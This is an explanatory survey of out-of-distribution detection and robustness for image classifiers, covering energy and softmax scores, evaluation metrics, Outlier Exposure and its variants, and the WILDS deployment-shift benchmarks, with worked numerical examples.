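# Training classifiers on offline data from the wild to recognise and handle unfamiliar inputs

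## Training data, deployment and the inputs a classifier has not seen

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one category, or class, from a fixed list. To build one, developers gather example inputs, label each with its class, and adjust the program's parameters until its outputs match the labels. They then deploy it on unlabelled inputs. This procedure relies on the assumption that the inputs met in use come from the same distribution as the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-world assumption. Inputs from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from a different distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD).

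In practice, the inputs a classifier receives after deployment often differ from its training data. In an example from the same survey, users of a food classifier upload selfies. Similarly, a driving system developed in summer has to work in winter. The classifier may then mislabel an input that belongs to one of its classes, which often lowers measured accuracy after deployment. It may also label an input that belongs to none of them. Research on OOD generalisation aims to keep labels correct when conditions change, while research on OOD detection aims to recognise inputs that should get no label.

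Operators of a deployed classifier can store the inputs it receives. These stored inputs are wild data, an unlabelled mixture of in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Wild data is easy to gather and includes examples of the OOD inputs that the classifier handles badly, but methods that train on it must work without knowing which inputs are OOD. Older methods do not use wild data and rely instead on the classifier's own scores, or on a separate collection of inputs known to lie outside its classes.

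### Predict the car in the snow, reject the deer

*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) gives a driving example in which developers train a vehicle classifier on pictures taken in sunny weather. In use, the classifier receives a picture of a car in the snow. The picture looks different from the training pictures, but "car" is one of the classes, so the classifier should predict it. The classifier also receives a picture of a deer, which fits none of the classes, so the system should reject it.

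The snow is a covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes but the relation between an input and its label, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. It also traces such shifts to blurred cameras, heavier fog than the designers anticipated, and a software module that supplies a temperature in the wrong unit. The deer is a semantic shift, in which the set of labels changes because a class appears that the training data did not contain.

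*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats changes in appearance and changes in class as independent, so one input, such as a deer in the snow, can show both. This makes the problem harder in practice, because a detector that reacts to any change in appearance will reject a snowy car along with the deer, while a classifier made very tolerant of unusual appearance may accept the deer as a vehicle.

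Authors use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) differently, which changes what counts as an error. Hodge and colleagues apply it to both shifts. *COOkeD* (2025) counts an input with covariate shift as in-distribution, because the classifier should be able to handle it. A detector that rejects the snowy car is therefore correct under the broad usage but mistaken under *COOkeD*'s. The broad usage works as long as writers specify which shift they mean.

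Operators may not always want a classifier to predict under covariate shift. Yang and colleagues give the example of medical images, where operators may want a very conservative model that makes predictions only on inputs just like its training data. Such a model might refer a picture from an unfamiliar scanner to a doctor even though the disease is one of its classes. Rare inputs also blur the line between familiar and unfamiliar. Hodge and colleagues mention a traffic sign that appears in only a few training images. The sign lies within the conditions the designers planned for, but the model may still fail on it.

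### From class scores to probabilities

The last layer of a neural-network classifier produces one number per class, known as a class score or logit. Scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the probability of class k is

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / [exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)]

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability.

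This arithmetic assigns no probability to "none of these". If the classes are car, truck and bus, the three probabilities for a picture of a deer still add up to one, so the highest is at least a third, and the program names that class. The highest probability can also be much larger, because taking exponentials turns small differences between scores into large ratios between probabilities. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise a top probability of 91% on average.

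They nevertheless proposed that same number, the maximum softmax probability, as a detection score. It is the probability of the predicted class, and a low value counts as a sign of an unfamiliar input. A figure of 91% for noise is absurd as a chance of being right, but detection can still work because real digits usually score even higher, so a threshold can separate most of them from the noise.

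### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a different summary of the same class scores. The energy score is minus the logarithm of the total that softmax divides by:

E = −log[exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)]

This formula sets the temperature parameter in the full definition to 1. Higher energy suggests an unknown input. Many papers plot negative energy, so that ID inputs get the higher values, and readers have to check the sign before comparing figures.

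To see how the two scores differ, suppose the classifier gives one input the class scores (5, 1, 0) and another (−1, −5, −6).

| Class scores | Sum of exponentials | Top softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 0 | 148.4 + 2.7 + 1.0 = 152.1 | 148.4 / 152.1 ≈ 0.98 | −log 152.1 ≈ −5.0 |
| −1, −5, −6 | 0.368 + 0.007 + 0.002 = 0.377 | 0.368 / 0.377 ≈ 0.98 | −log 0.377 ≈ +1.0 |

Each score in the lower row is 6 less than the one above it. Subtracting 6 from every score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when softmax divides. Both inputs therefore get the same probabilities, and no threshold on the top probability can separate them. The factor does not cancel in the energy, which rises by exactly 6. A rule that rejects any input with energy above zero accepts the input with scores (5, 1, 0) and rejects the other.

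Softmax measures how far the top class score is ahead of the rest, whereas the energy depends mostly on how high that score is. The network produced strong evidence for one class in the upper row but only weak evidence for every class in the lower row, where the leading class is merely the least weak. Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the top class score. In the example, −5.02 + 5 and 0.98 − 1 both give about −0.02. ID inputs tend to have a low energy and a high top score, so adding the two cancels part of the signal. Liu and colleagues also compare two real images, a photograph from the training distribution and a house number from outside it. The top probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, and the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

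Ordinary training gives only a partial reason to think that the overall level of the scores tracks familiarity. It minimises the negative logarithm of the right class's probability, and adding the same number to every score does not change this loss. Liu and colleagues argue from the gradient of the loss that training still tends to lower the energy of ID inputs, because it pushes up the score of the right class. But the training data contain no deer, so nothing in the loss keeps the energy of a deer high.

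*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to the whole family of scores, including energy. These scores measure how well some known label fits, not whether the input is new. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs. In one experiment, the researchers trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required the features that distinguish a dog from a cat, and its internal representations of the two overlapped. A detector that measured distance in that representation gave a dog a more suspicious score than an image from a known class in only 53.7% of comparisons, barely better than chance.

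Li and colleagues observe that one cannot generally identify the features that matter without access to OOD data. This supports using wild data, which contain some OOD data. They do not draw this conclusion themselves; they hold that training on collected outliers also fails to fix the mismatch. Measuring how much such training helps in practice requires experiments and a way to count errors.

### Counting the errors

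A detector consists of a score and a threshold. It can reject an input from a known class, which is a false alarm, or accept one from an unknown class, which is a miss. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, so a miss rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

FPR95 is the share of unknown inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID inputs pass, which fixes the false alarm rate at 5%. A lower FPR95 is better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) defines FPR95 for a score S that is higher for suspicious inputs. The threshold τ is the 95th percentile of S on ID data, and FPR95 is the probability that S ≤ τ for an OOD input.

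FPR stands for "false positive rate". In the literature on wild data, a positive is an ID input, so a false positive is an unknown input that the detector has accepted, such as the deer that passes as a car. This can confuse readers at first, because in medicine or fire safety a positive is an alarm. Bai and colleagues state the wild-data convention explicitly. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (2022), which introduced the WOODS method for wild data, also uses it, as do Liu and colleagues.

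Other papers use the opposite convention. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, sets the threshold so that at least 95% of anomalies are caught, then counts the clean inputs the detector flags. *What Information Matters?* (2026) likewise describes FPR95 as the share of ID inputs mistaken for OOD. Both measures are sensible, but they can differ widely for the same detector, so figures from papers with opposite conventions are not directly comparable.

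Suppose a detector with an FPR95 of 11.5% receives 10,000 inputs, of which 9,900 belong to known classes and 100 do not.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 known inputs | 9,405 | 495 |
| 100 unknown inputs | about 12 | about 88 |

The detector rejects about 88 of the 100 unknown inputs. It also rejects 495 known ones, because the 5% false alarm rate applies to a much larger group, so only about 15% of the rejected inputs are unknown. With 5,000 inputs of each kind, the same detector at the same threshold would reject 4,425 unknown and 250 known inputs, and about 95% of the rejected inputs would be unknown. FPR95 is the same in both cases because it does not account for how common unknown inputs are, although this heavily affects how useful the detector is to its operator.

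AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it is the chance that a random unknown input is scored as more unfamiliar than a random ID input, with ties counted as half. For example, suppose three ID inputs have energies −9, −7 and −5 and two unknown inputs have energies −6 and −2. The unknown input has the higher energy in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The swapped meaning of "positive" does not affect AUROC because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, reversing both the labels and the sign of the score leaves it unchanged. Their digit classifier, which had 91% confidence in random noise, had an AUROC of 0.90 on that noise.

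An AUROC can also fall below 0.5. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained a classifier on photographs of apple leaves, labelled as healthy or as having one of four diseases, and then tested it on pictures of flowers. With the maximum softmax probability as the score, the AUROC was 0.415, meaning that flowers tended to score as slightly more familiar than apple leaves. Switching to the energy score without retraining gave 0.404. On pictures of cars, the switch raised the AUROC from 0.482 to 0.516, which is still close to guessing. The energy score's advantage in the (5, 1, 0) example may therefore not appear in a given network.

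The two measures can rank detectors differently. Shah trained one version of the classifier with a separate yes-or-no output for each disease, and another with extra pictures from outside the leaf classes. On flowers, the second had a better AUROC (0.826 against 0.794) but a worse FPR95 (84.7% against 74.5%). AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones no operator would choose, while *OOD-RL-Bench* notes that a deployed detector works at a single threshold. Neither measure accounts for how rare unknown inputs are, so Hendrycks and Gimpel add a third, the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the proportion of unknown inputs in the test.

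### Offline and online learning

Learning from wild data can be offline or online. In offline learning, the operators collect and store a sample, then train on that fixed set; the classifier and its detector stay the same until someone retrains them. In online learning, the system updates as new inputs arrive, perhaps after every one. A camera network that saves a month of pictures and sends them to the developers for retraining supplies data for offline learning, even though every picture comes from deployment. "Offline" here describes how the training uses the data, not where the data were collected, although Yang and colleagues use the phrase "collected offline" for outlier sets gathered away from the place of use.

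With a fixed sample, developers can repeat the training, compare methods on equal terms and test the finished model before release. But the sample goes out of date. If the unknown inputs are deer and cyclists when the data is collected, and electric scooters appear a year later, the sample contains no examples of scooters. An online method could adjust to them, but each update changes a system that somebody has already checked. For safety-critical systems, Hodge and colleagues call for independent testing before deployment and a plan for monitoring and updates afterwards. GRASP Lab's *Bridging Offline Design and Online Adaptation in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* describes a project that combines the two modes by designing a system offline and then monitoring its safety online, with a feedback loop between the two phases.

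"Safety-aware learning from offline wild data" is one of three strands of a project at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Li and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild*, list the other two as online wild data and foundation models (large models that serve many tasks). The US National Science Foundation announced the project in October 2023 as part of a $10.9 million programme on safe learning systems. The project aimed to develop algorithms and theory for detecting data outside the normal distribution, and to make safety an objective of training rather than adding it later.

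## Confidence scores and training on clean outliers, from 2016

### Scores from an unchanged network

A post-hoc score works on an already trained classifier and needs neither outliers nor retraining. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the maximum softmax probability as such a score on images, text and speech. One of their networks was trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cars, cats and ships. It gave photographs of unrelated scenes an average top probability of 72%, and the AUROC for detecting them was 0.95. Detection got worse when the unfamiliar inputs were closer to the training data. A classifier of handwritten digits reached 0.85 on printed characters, and a program that labels parts of speech, trained on newspaper text, reached only 0.61 on blogs. The blogs are a covariate shift, because their words still belong to the known parts of speech,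 so an operator may not want to reject them.

Two successors followed in 2018. ODIN, by Liang, Li and Srikant, keeps the maximum softmax probability but sharpens the contrast. It divides the class scores by a temperature before applying softmax, and it first nudges every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, which tends to help ID images more than unknown ones. The Mahalanobis score, by Lee and colleagues, uses the network's internal features instead of its class scores. It fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the features of each class and measures how far a new input lies from the nearest class centre:

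M(x) = min over classes c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here h is the feature vector of the input, μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features spread. How well this score worked depended heavily on the kind of unknown input. When Liu and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 classifier, FPR95 was 15.0% on textures but 68.6% on photographs of places, while the maximum softmax probability gave about 59% on both. All three scores stayed in use as baselines, including in *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024).

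Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that softmax confidence can fail badly far from the training data in networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). Liu and colleagues cite this result in their case against softmax confidence. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so the network computes a patchwork of linear functions, each valid in its own region. A straight line leading away from the data eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from there every class score changes at a constant rate. Suppose the scores for car, truck and bus start at zero and rise by 2, 1 and 0 per unit of distance. After ten units they are 20, 10 and 0, and the top probability is 0.99995, which keeps approaching 1 as the input moves further away.

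The energy score also fails here, because the energy at that point is about −20, which makes the input look extremely familiar. The Mahalanobis distance does grow along such a line, because the class scores cannot change unless the features move. But pixel values have a fixed range, so no photograph lies arbitrarily far away, and the theorem does not determine how confident a network will be about a photograph of a deer.

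### Outlier Exposure

As Shah points out, post-hoc scores share a limitation: they come from a model that never encountered an unknown input in training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, supplied such inputs. Their method, Outlier Exposure (OE), fine-tunes a classifier on its labelled data and on auxiliary outliers together. For K classes it minimises

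average over labelled inputs of [−log p_y(x)] + λ · average over outliers of [−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′)]

The left-hand term is the ordinary classification loss, where p_y is the predicted probability of the right class. The right-hand term is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction. It is smallest when every class gets probability 1/K, so training pushes predictions on outliers towards equal probabilities for all classes. The weight λ was 0.5 for images. After training, the detection score is still the maximum softmax probability.

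For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained the detector on outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web pictures, and tested it on other datasets. They measured the share of ID images that the detector wrongly flagged when its threshold caught 95% of the unknown ones. Training on outliers reduced this share from 34.9% to 9.5%. For CIFAR-100, a companion set with 100 classes, the share fell from 62.7% to 38.5%. These figures are not comparable with the FPR95 figures of Liu and colleagues, which follow the opposite convention.

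The outliers helped even when they looked unlike the test inputs. A house-number classifier trained with only natural photographs as outliers became better at rejecting icons, with false alarms falling from 11.4% to 0.3%. The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers and measured an area under the precision-recall curve of 78.5%. With 30 classes it rose to 85.1%, and further classes added almost nothing. About 50,000 of the web images worked nearly as well as a larger sample. When the outliers were noisy copies of the training images, the classifier learned only to recognise the noise.

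### Energy fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues kept the outliers but replaced the uniform target with a target for the energy. They add λ times the following loss to the classification loss:

L_energy = average over labelled inputs of [max(0, E(x) − m_in)]² + average over outliers of [max(0, m_out − E(x′))]²

Each part is a squared hinge, which is zero on one side of a margin and grows quadratically on the other. Labelled inputs incur a penalty when their energy is above m_in, and outliers incur one when theirs is below m_out. For CIFAR-10 the best margins were m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, with λ = 0.1. (The main text of the paper lists the candidate values for the two margins the wrong way round; the appendix has them right.)

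The ten-class CIFAR-10 network assigned the house number to one class with probability 0.99, and the image's energy was −7.11. In a training step on this image, the energy is 2.11 below the outlier margin, so the penalty before weighting is 2.11², or about 4.45. Raising class score k lowers the energy at a rate equal to pₖ, so the weighted gradient on that score is 0.1 × 2 × 2.11 × pₖ, which is 0.42 for the leading class and about 0.0005 for each of the others. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the step lowers the leading score and barely changes the other nine.

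Under OE, the gradient on score k is λ(pₖ − 1/K). For the same image, it is 0.5 × (0.99 − 0.1) ≈ 0.45 for the leading class and about −0.05 for each of the others, so the step lowers the leading score and slightly raises the rest. With either loss, the optimiser changes the scores by adjusting weights that all images share, and the labelled images in the same batch preserve the classifier's ability to recognise its classes.

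The first steps are similar in size, but the two losses stop at different points because each shapes the score that its own detector uses. If all ten scores equal 5, the prediction is uniform and the OE loss is at its minimum, but the energy is −7.3 and the hinge still applies. If one score is 5 and the others are −5, the top probability exceeds 0.999, but the energy is almost exactly −5 and the hinge term vanishes.

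Liu and colleagues compared the methods with the same outlier collection and averaged the results over six test sets of unknown images:

| Method | Uses outliers in training | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | no | 51.0% | 80.4% |
| ODIN | no | 35.7% | 74.6% |
| Mahalanobis | no | 37.1% | 54.0% |
| Energy score | no | 33.0% | 73.6% |
| Outlier Exposure | yes | 8.5% | 58.1% |
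| Energy fine-tuning | yes | 3.3% | 47.6% |

On CIFAR-10, training on outliers helped far more than changing the score. The results were less clear on CIFAR-100, where Mahalanobis beat OE without using any outliers, and even the best method accepted almost half of the unknown images. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once, with a single random seed, so small differences in the table mean little. Fine-tuning hardly affected classification on CIFAR-10, where the test error was 5.2% before fine-tuning, 5.3% after OE and 4.9% after energy fine-tuning.

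### Outliers made near the edge of a class

Where no suitable outliers exist, developers can generate them. In an early method, Lee and colleagues trained an image generator alongside the classifier to produce pictures near the classifier's decision boundary. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this method on CIFAR-10. At a threshold that caught 95% of unknown images, the false alarm rate was 32.3% without outliers, 37.3% with generated ones, and 11.8% after further training on real outliers. They used the generator's default settings for every test set, whereas Lee and colleagues had tuned theirs for each, so the comparison understates what a tuned generator can do. However, a real operator would also have to work without tuning the generator to each test set.

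VOS (virtual outlier synthesis), which Du and colleagues published in 2022, samples outliers among the network's internal features instead of using images. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) describes how VOS fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, draws samples from the regions where that Gaussian has low density, and passes them through the last part of the network as training outliers. For a single feature with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, the least likely 1% of draws would be values below about 4.8 or above about 15.2. NPOS (non-parametric outlier synthesis), by Tao and colleagues in 2023, replaces the Gaussian with distances between training examples. It treats examples whose nearest neighbours are unusually distant as the edge of the data and samples around them.

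Both methods aim for outliers near the edge of a class because outliers elsewhere help little or do harm. The classifier usually already scores a point far from every class as unfamiliar, so the point's loss and gradient are close to zero. A point in the middle of a class is indistinguishable from a known input. Outliers near the edge help the classifier learn where a class ends. But rare members of a class, such as an unusual traffic sign, also lie near its edge, and these methods risk training the network to reject them. The methods also cannot represent an unknown class whose features overlap the centre of a known one, as the dogs overlapped the cats in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

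Mixed outliers lie between real images and synthetic features. MixOE, by Zhang and colleagues, blends an ID image with an outlier, pixel by pixel, and blends the targets in the same proportion. A picture that is 70% car and 30% deer gets a target of 70% "car" plus 30% of the uniform distribution. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested MixOE on CIFAR-10, with pictures of other everyday objects as the unknown inputs. FPR95 was 51.5% for MixOE, 48.2% for a network trained without outliers, and 19.8% for plain OE. Zhang and colleagues designed MixOE for classes that differ only in fine detail, unlike those in CIFAR-10, but the result is still a reason not to assume that harder outliers are better.

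### A known car in the outlier set

All these methods assume that the training outliers resemble the unfamiliar inputs seen in deployment closely enough for the training to generalise to them. They also assume that no training outlier belongs to a known class.

The house-number classifier learned to reject icons, which shows that training outliers can resemble the unfamiliar inputs only loosely. If the resemblance is too loose, a developer can widen the outlier set artificially. DAL, by Wang and colleagues in 2023, trains on the worst case within a fixed distance of the outlier distribution. In tests on CIFAR-100 by Wan and colleagues, DAL lowered FPR95 from OE's 54.8% to 47.3% on very different images, such as digits and textures, but raised it from 30.7% to 35.3% on other everyday objects. Training for more distant inputs seems to have made the classifier somewhat worse at detecting near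 ones.

A breach of the assumption about known classes has effects that follow from the formulas. Suppose some photographs of cars end up among the outliers of a ten-class classifier, and it cannot tell them from its labelled cars. The labelled cars pull the probability of "car" towards 1, while the stray ones pull it towards 0.1. OE reaches its minimum at

p_car = (1 + w/K) / (1 + w), where w = λ × (share of cars among outliers) / (share of cars in the labelled data)

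If cars make up 10% of the labelled data and 1% of the outliers, w is 0.05 and the probability settles at about 0.96. If they make up 10% of both, it settles at 0.70. "Car" remains the most likely class in either case, but the lower probability makes cars harder for the detector to distinguish from unknown inputs.

Energy fine-tuning pushes the energy of labelled cars down towards −23 and the energy of cars among the outliers up towards −5. If cars make up 1% of the outliers, their energy settles at −21.4, and at 10% it settles at −14. The classification loss does not counteract this shift, because it does not depend on the overall level of the class scores.

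The squared hinge also gives the largest gradients to the wrong images. A stray car with an energy of −23 is 18 below the outlier margin, so the gradient on its leading score is 0.1 × 2 × 18 = 3.6, compared with 0.42 for the genuine outlier with an energy of −7.11. OE's gradient can never exceed 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 in this setting. Energy fine-tuning won the comparison on clean outliers, but a few very familiar images wrongly included among the outliers can dominate its outlier term.

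Even the benchmark outliers may not have been clean. Hendrycks and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both report removing web images that appear in CIFAR, which eliminates copies but not other photographs of cars or cats. Their good results suggest that these remaining images do little harm when each known class is rare among the outliers, as the formulas predict. In wild data, however, known classes may be common. If 90% of a wild sample is ID and an operator treats the whole sample as outliers, the same arithmetic gives known inputs an energy of about −14.5.

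### Softer labels for outliers

Wan and colleagues question another feature of OE, its use of the same target for every outlier. A school bus outlier is more like a truck than a cat, but a uniform target penalises the network for giving truck a higher probability. Their method, Adaptive Confidence OE (AOE), derives the target from the network's own prediction. It divides the class scores by a temperature T above 1 before applying softmax, which flattens the probabilities but keeps their order. For classes truck, cat and dog, suppose a school bus gets scores of 4, 1 and 0. The prediction is 94%, 5% and 2%, and at T = 2 the target becomes 74%, 16% and 10%, whereas OE's target is a third for each. The network learns T during training. One part of the loss pulls the softened target towards uniform, and another pulls the prediction towards the softened target.

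Wan and colleagues support the idea with a proof that too much flattening lowers an upper bound on the separation between ID and OOD confidence. A lower ceiling does not show that the actual separation falls, so the case rests on the experiments. Compared with OE, the version that trains T and the network jointly changed FPR95 as follows:

| Labelled data | Unknown inputs | OE | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|
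| CIFAR-10 | other everyday objects | 19.8% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | digits, textures, places | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | other everyday objects | 30.7% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | digits, textures, places | 54.8% | 46.1% |

Much of the gain of almost nine points may come from repairing a weak OE baseline rather than from preserving the likeness between buses and trucks. In one control experiment, giving the outliers random soft labels, which carry no information about similarity, lowered the 54.8% to 50.2%, about half of the improvement. In another, Wan and colleagues replaced the ResNet-18 network with a WideResNet. OE alone then reached 36.3%, and AOE improved this only to 35.0%.

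AOE relaxes the requirement that an outlier be equally unlike every known class. It should also push down the car score less when a car is included among the outliers by mistake. If the network gives the car a probability of 0.99, the target at T = 2 is about 0.77 in a ten-class problem. With that target held fixed, the gradient on the leading score, before weighting, is 0.22 instead of OE's 0.89. These figures are only calculated, because Wan and colleagues did not report a test with known classes among the outliers. They acknowledge that AOE's advantage fades when outliers have little in common with any class, because the softened targets are then nearly uniform.

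### Outliers painted into street scenes

Ilyas and colleagues reduce the need to collect outliers that resemble deployment by painting unusual objects into images of the deployment setting. Their method, SynOE-OD, trains an object detector, a program that draws boxes around objects and labels each box. The researchers used ChatGPT to list 90 objects that would be unusual in a street, including penguins and sofas. They used an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to paint these over cars and other known objects or onto empty road. They then redrew the boxes with Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects named in a text prompt, and trained the final detector to recognise the painted objects as one additional class.

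The main measure was average precision (AP), which is higher when a detector finds more objects with accurate boxes and few false detections. SynOE-OD, built on Grounding DINO, reached 55.6% on real road obstacles, against 48.5% for the best earlier method, and 29.4% against 22.7% on anomalous road scenes from the web. A detector trained with VOS on the same street images found 16 of 557 road obstacles. A version of SynOE-OD found 474 but also made 471 false detections. VOS was at a disadvantage in this test because it scores only the boxes the detector has already proposed, and an ordinary detector learns to ignore unlabelled objects.

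Ilyas and colleagues checked whether the painted objects had to match those in the tests by removing the 20 categories that occur in both. On one test of lost cargo and other road hazards, the AP of the Grounding DINO version fell from 29.2% to 25.6%. Removing 20 categories that occur in none of the tests lowered it to 25.1%. Reducing variety therefore lowered the AP as much as removing matching objects, which agrees with what Hendrycks and colleagues had found for photographs. Adding training images from the same country and camera setup as the test raised the AP to 33.5%, so similar scenery still helped.

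Painting also produced known inputs with outlier labels. The generator was supposed to replace 9,952 cars with outliers, but it turned 1,307 of them into different cars. Trained on these uncorrected labels, the detector learned to treat some cars as unknown objects, and its AP on ordinary cars was 51.0%. Ilyas and colleagues used Grounding DINO to find the failures and restored the original images, which raised the AP to 54.7%. AP on the web scenes also fell, from 29.3% to 20.1%, when they left 2,741 painted outliers in the images unlabelled, so that the detector treated them as background.

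## Measuring the deployment gap and training to predict across it, from 2018

Training on outliers helps a classifier reject the deer, but it does not make the car in the snow easier to recognise. By 2018 researchers in several fields had shown that classifiers lose accuracy when used in new places. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) cites two such results from that year, one on wildlife cameras and one on chest X-rays from different hospitals. It also cites a study by Beede and colleagues of a system in actual use, as evidence that a change of site lowers accuracy. Google had built the system to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and MIT Technology Review reported in 2020 that it was highly accurate in the laboratory but not in real life.

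WILDS is a benchmark of ten datasets for measuring how much performance drops in deployment and which training methods reduce the drop. Single cases do not show either under controlled conditions. Each dataset records the environment each example came from, such as the camera or hospital, and most test examples come from environments absent from the training data. "Out-of-distribution" in WILDS therefore mostly means known classes in unfamiliar environments.

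### Familiar and unfamiliar sites

A camera trap is a fixed camera triggered by heat or movement. The WILDS camera-trap dataset has 203,029 pictures from 323 traps, sorted into 182 classes, one of which is "empty". Koh and colleagues divided the traps at random, with 243 for training, 32 for tuning and 48 for testing. To measure performance at familiar sites, they held back pictures that the training traps took on days not used for training. Their main measure is macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes so that a rare species counts as much as a common one. A species has a high F1 score when the classifier finds most of its pictures and rarely labels other pictures as that species.

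In the pathology dataset, the classifier has to decide whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. The slides come from five Dutch hospitals. Three supply the training data, a fourth the tuning data and the fifth the test data. Half of the patches in each set contain tumour, so guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over all training examples, gave these results:

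| Task and measure | Familiar sites | Unfamiliar sites |
|---|---|---|
| Camera traps, macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camera traps, average accuracy | 75.7% | 71.6% |
| Pathology slides, average accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |

On camera-trap pictures, average accuracy fell by only four points. About a third of the pictures are empty, and a few common species make up much of the rest, so this average can stay high while the classifier gets much worse at rare species, which ecologists often care about most.

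Accuracy can also differ between two test sets because one is harder. Koh and colleagues tested this on the hospital data by moving one of the ten test slides into the training data. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so unfamiliarity explains at least half of the gap. The drop in accuracy also depended on the hospital. The same networks scored 84.9% on the tuning hospital, and the researchers had picked the test hospital because its slides looked the most unusual. Accuracy on the test hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across ten training runs that differed only in their random seed.

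Koh and colleagues selected datasets in which the shift caused a large drop. They left out several others, including reviews of new product categories on Amazon, where many of the drops were modest. The drops in the table may therefore be larger than those a change of site usually causes.

Later models have surpassed these baselines. Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, a page that collects published results, lists a top macro F1 of 46.0 on unfamiliar traps. That entry, dated December 2022, is for FLYP, a method for fine-tuning large pretrained image models. Most of the improvement over 31.0 seems to come from the larger model, because ordinary training of a large vision transformer reached 41.4 on the same list. FLYP scores 59.9 on familiar traps, according to Wizwand's *Wildlife Species Classification on WILDS-iWildCam ID (test)*. Scores have risen on both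 kinds of trap, but the gap is still 13.9 points, compared with 16.0 in 2020.

Progress on the unseen hospital has been greater. Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)* lists 95.4% for a self-supervised vision transformer and 92.1% for ordinary training with targeted augmentation, both dated July 2024. Augmentation means training on altered copies of the images. It suits this dataset because the hospitals differ mainly in how they stain their slides. Developers can imitate those differences by changing colours, but they have no equally simple way to imitate a new forest.

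### Weighting the training examples

Importance weighting makes each training example count according to how common such inputs are in deployment. It goes back at least to a paper by Shimodaira in 2000. Let p_train(x) and p_deploy(x) be the densities of input x in the training data and in deployment. Then

average deployment loss = average over training examples of [w(x) · loss], with w(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_train(x)

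The equality follows from multiplying and dividing the deployment density by the training density. It requires strict covariate shift, because the loss for a given input must be the same in training and deployment.

Suppose 90% of a vehicle classifier's training pictures show sunny weather and 10% show snow, while deployment is half and half. A sunny picture gets the weight 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and a snowy one gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The developers are choosing between two classifiers:

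| | Error in sun | Error in snow | Unweighted training average | Weighted training average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 2% | 30% | 4.8% | 16% |
| Classifier B | 6% | 10% | 6.4% | 8% |

Without weights, the developers choose A. The weighted averages equal the error rates in deployment, and they favour B.

In practice nobody knows the two densities, but developers can estimate their ratio by training a second classifier to tell unlabelled deployment pictures from training pictures, using equal numbers of each. If this classifier gives a picture probability d of coming from deployment, the picture's weight is d/(1 − d). For a snowy picture, the ideal d is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.83, which again gives a weight of 5.

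Large weights make the estimate noisy. In the example, 1,000 training pictures have an effective sample size of 360 by the usual formula, (Σw)²/Σw². If the training data contain no pictures with snow, there are none to weight. The assumption about labels can also fail. Camera traps differ in how often each species passes, so a blurred shape that is probably a fox at one site may more likely be an agouti at another, and weighting by appearance can't correct for that.

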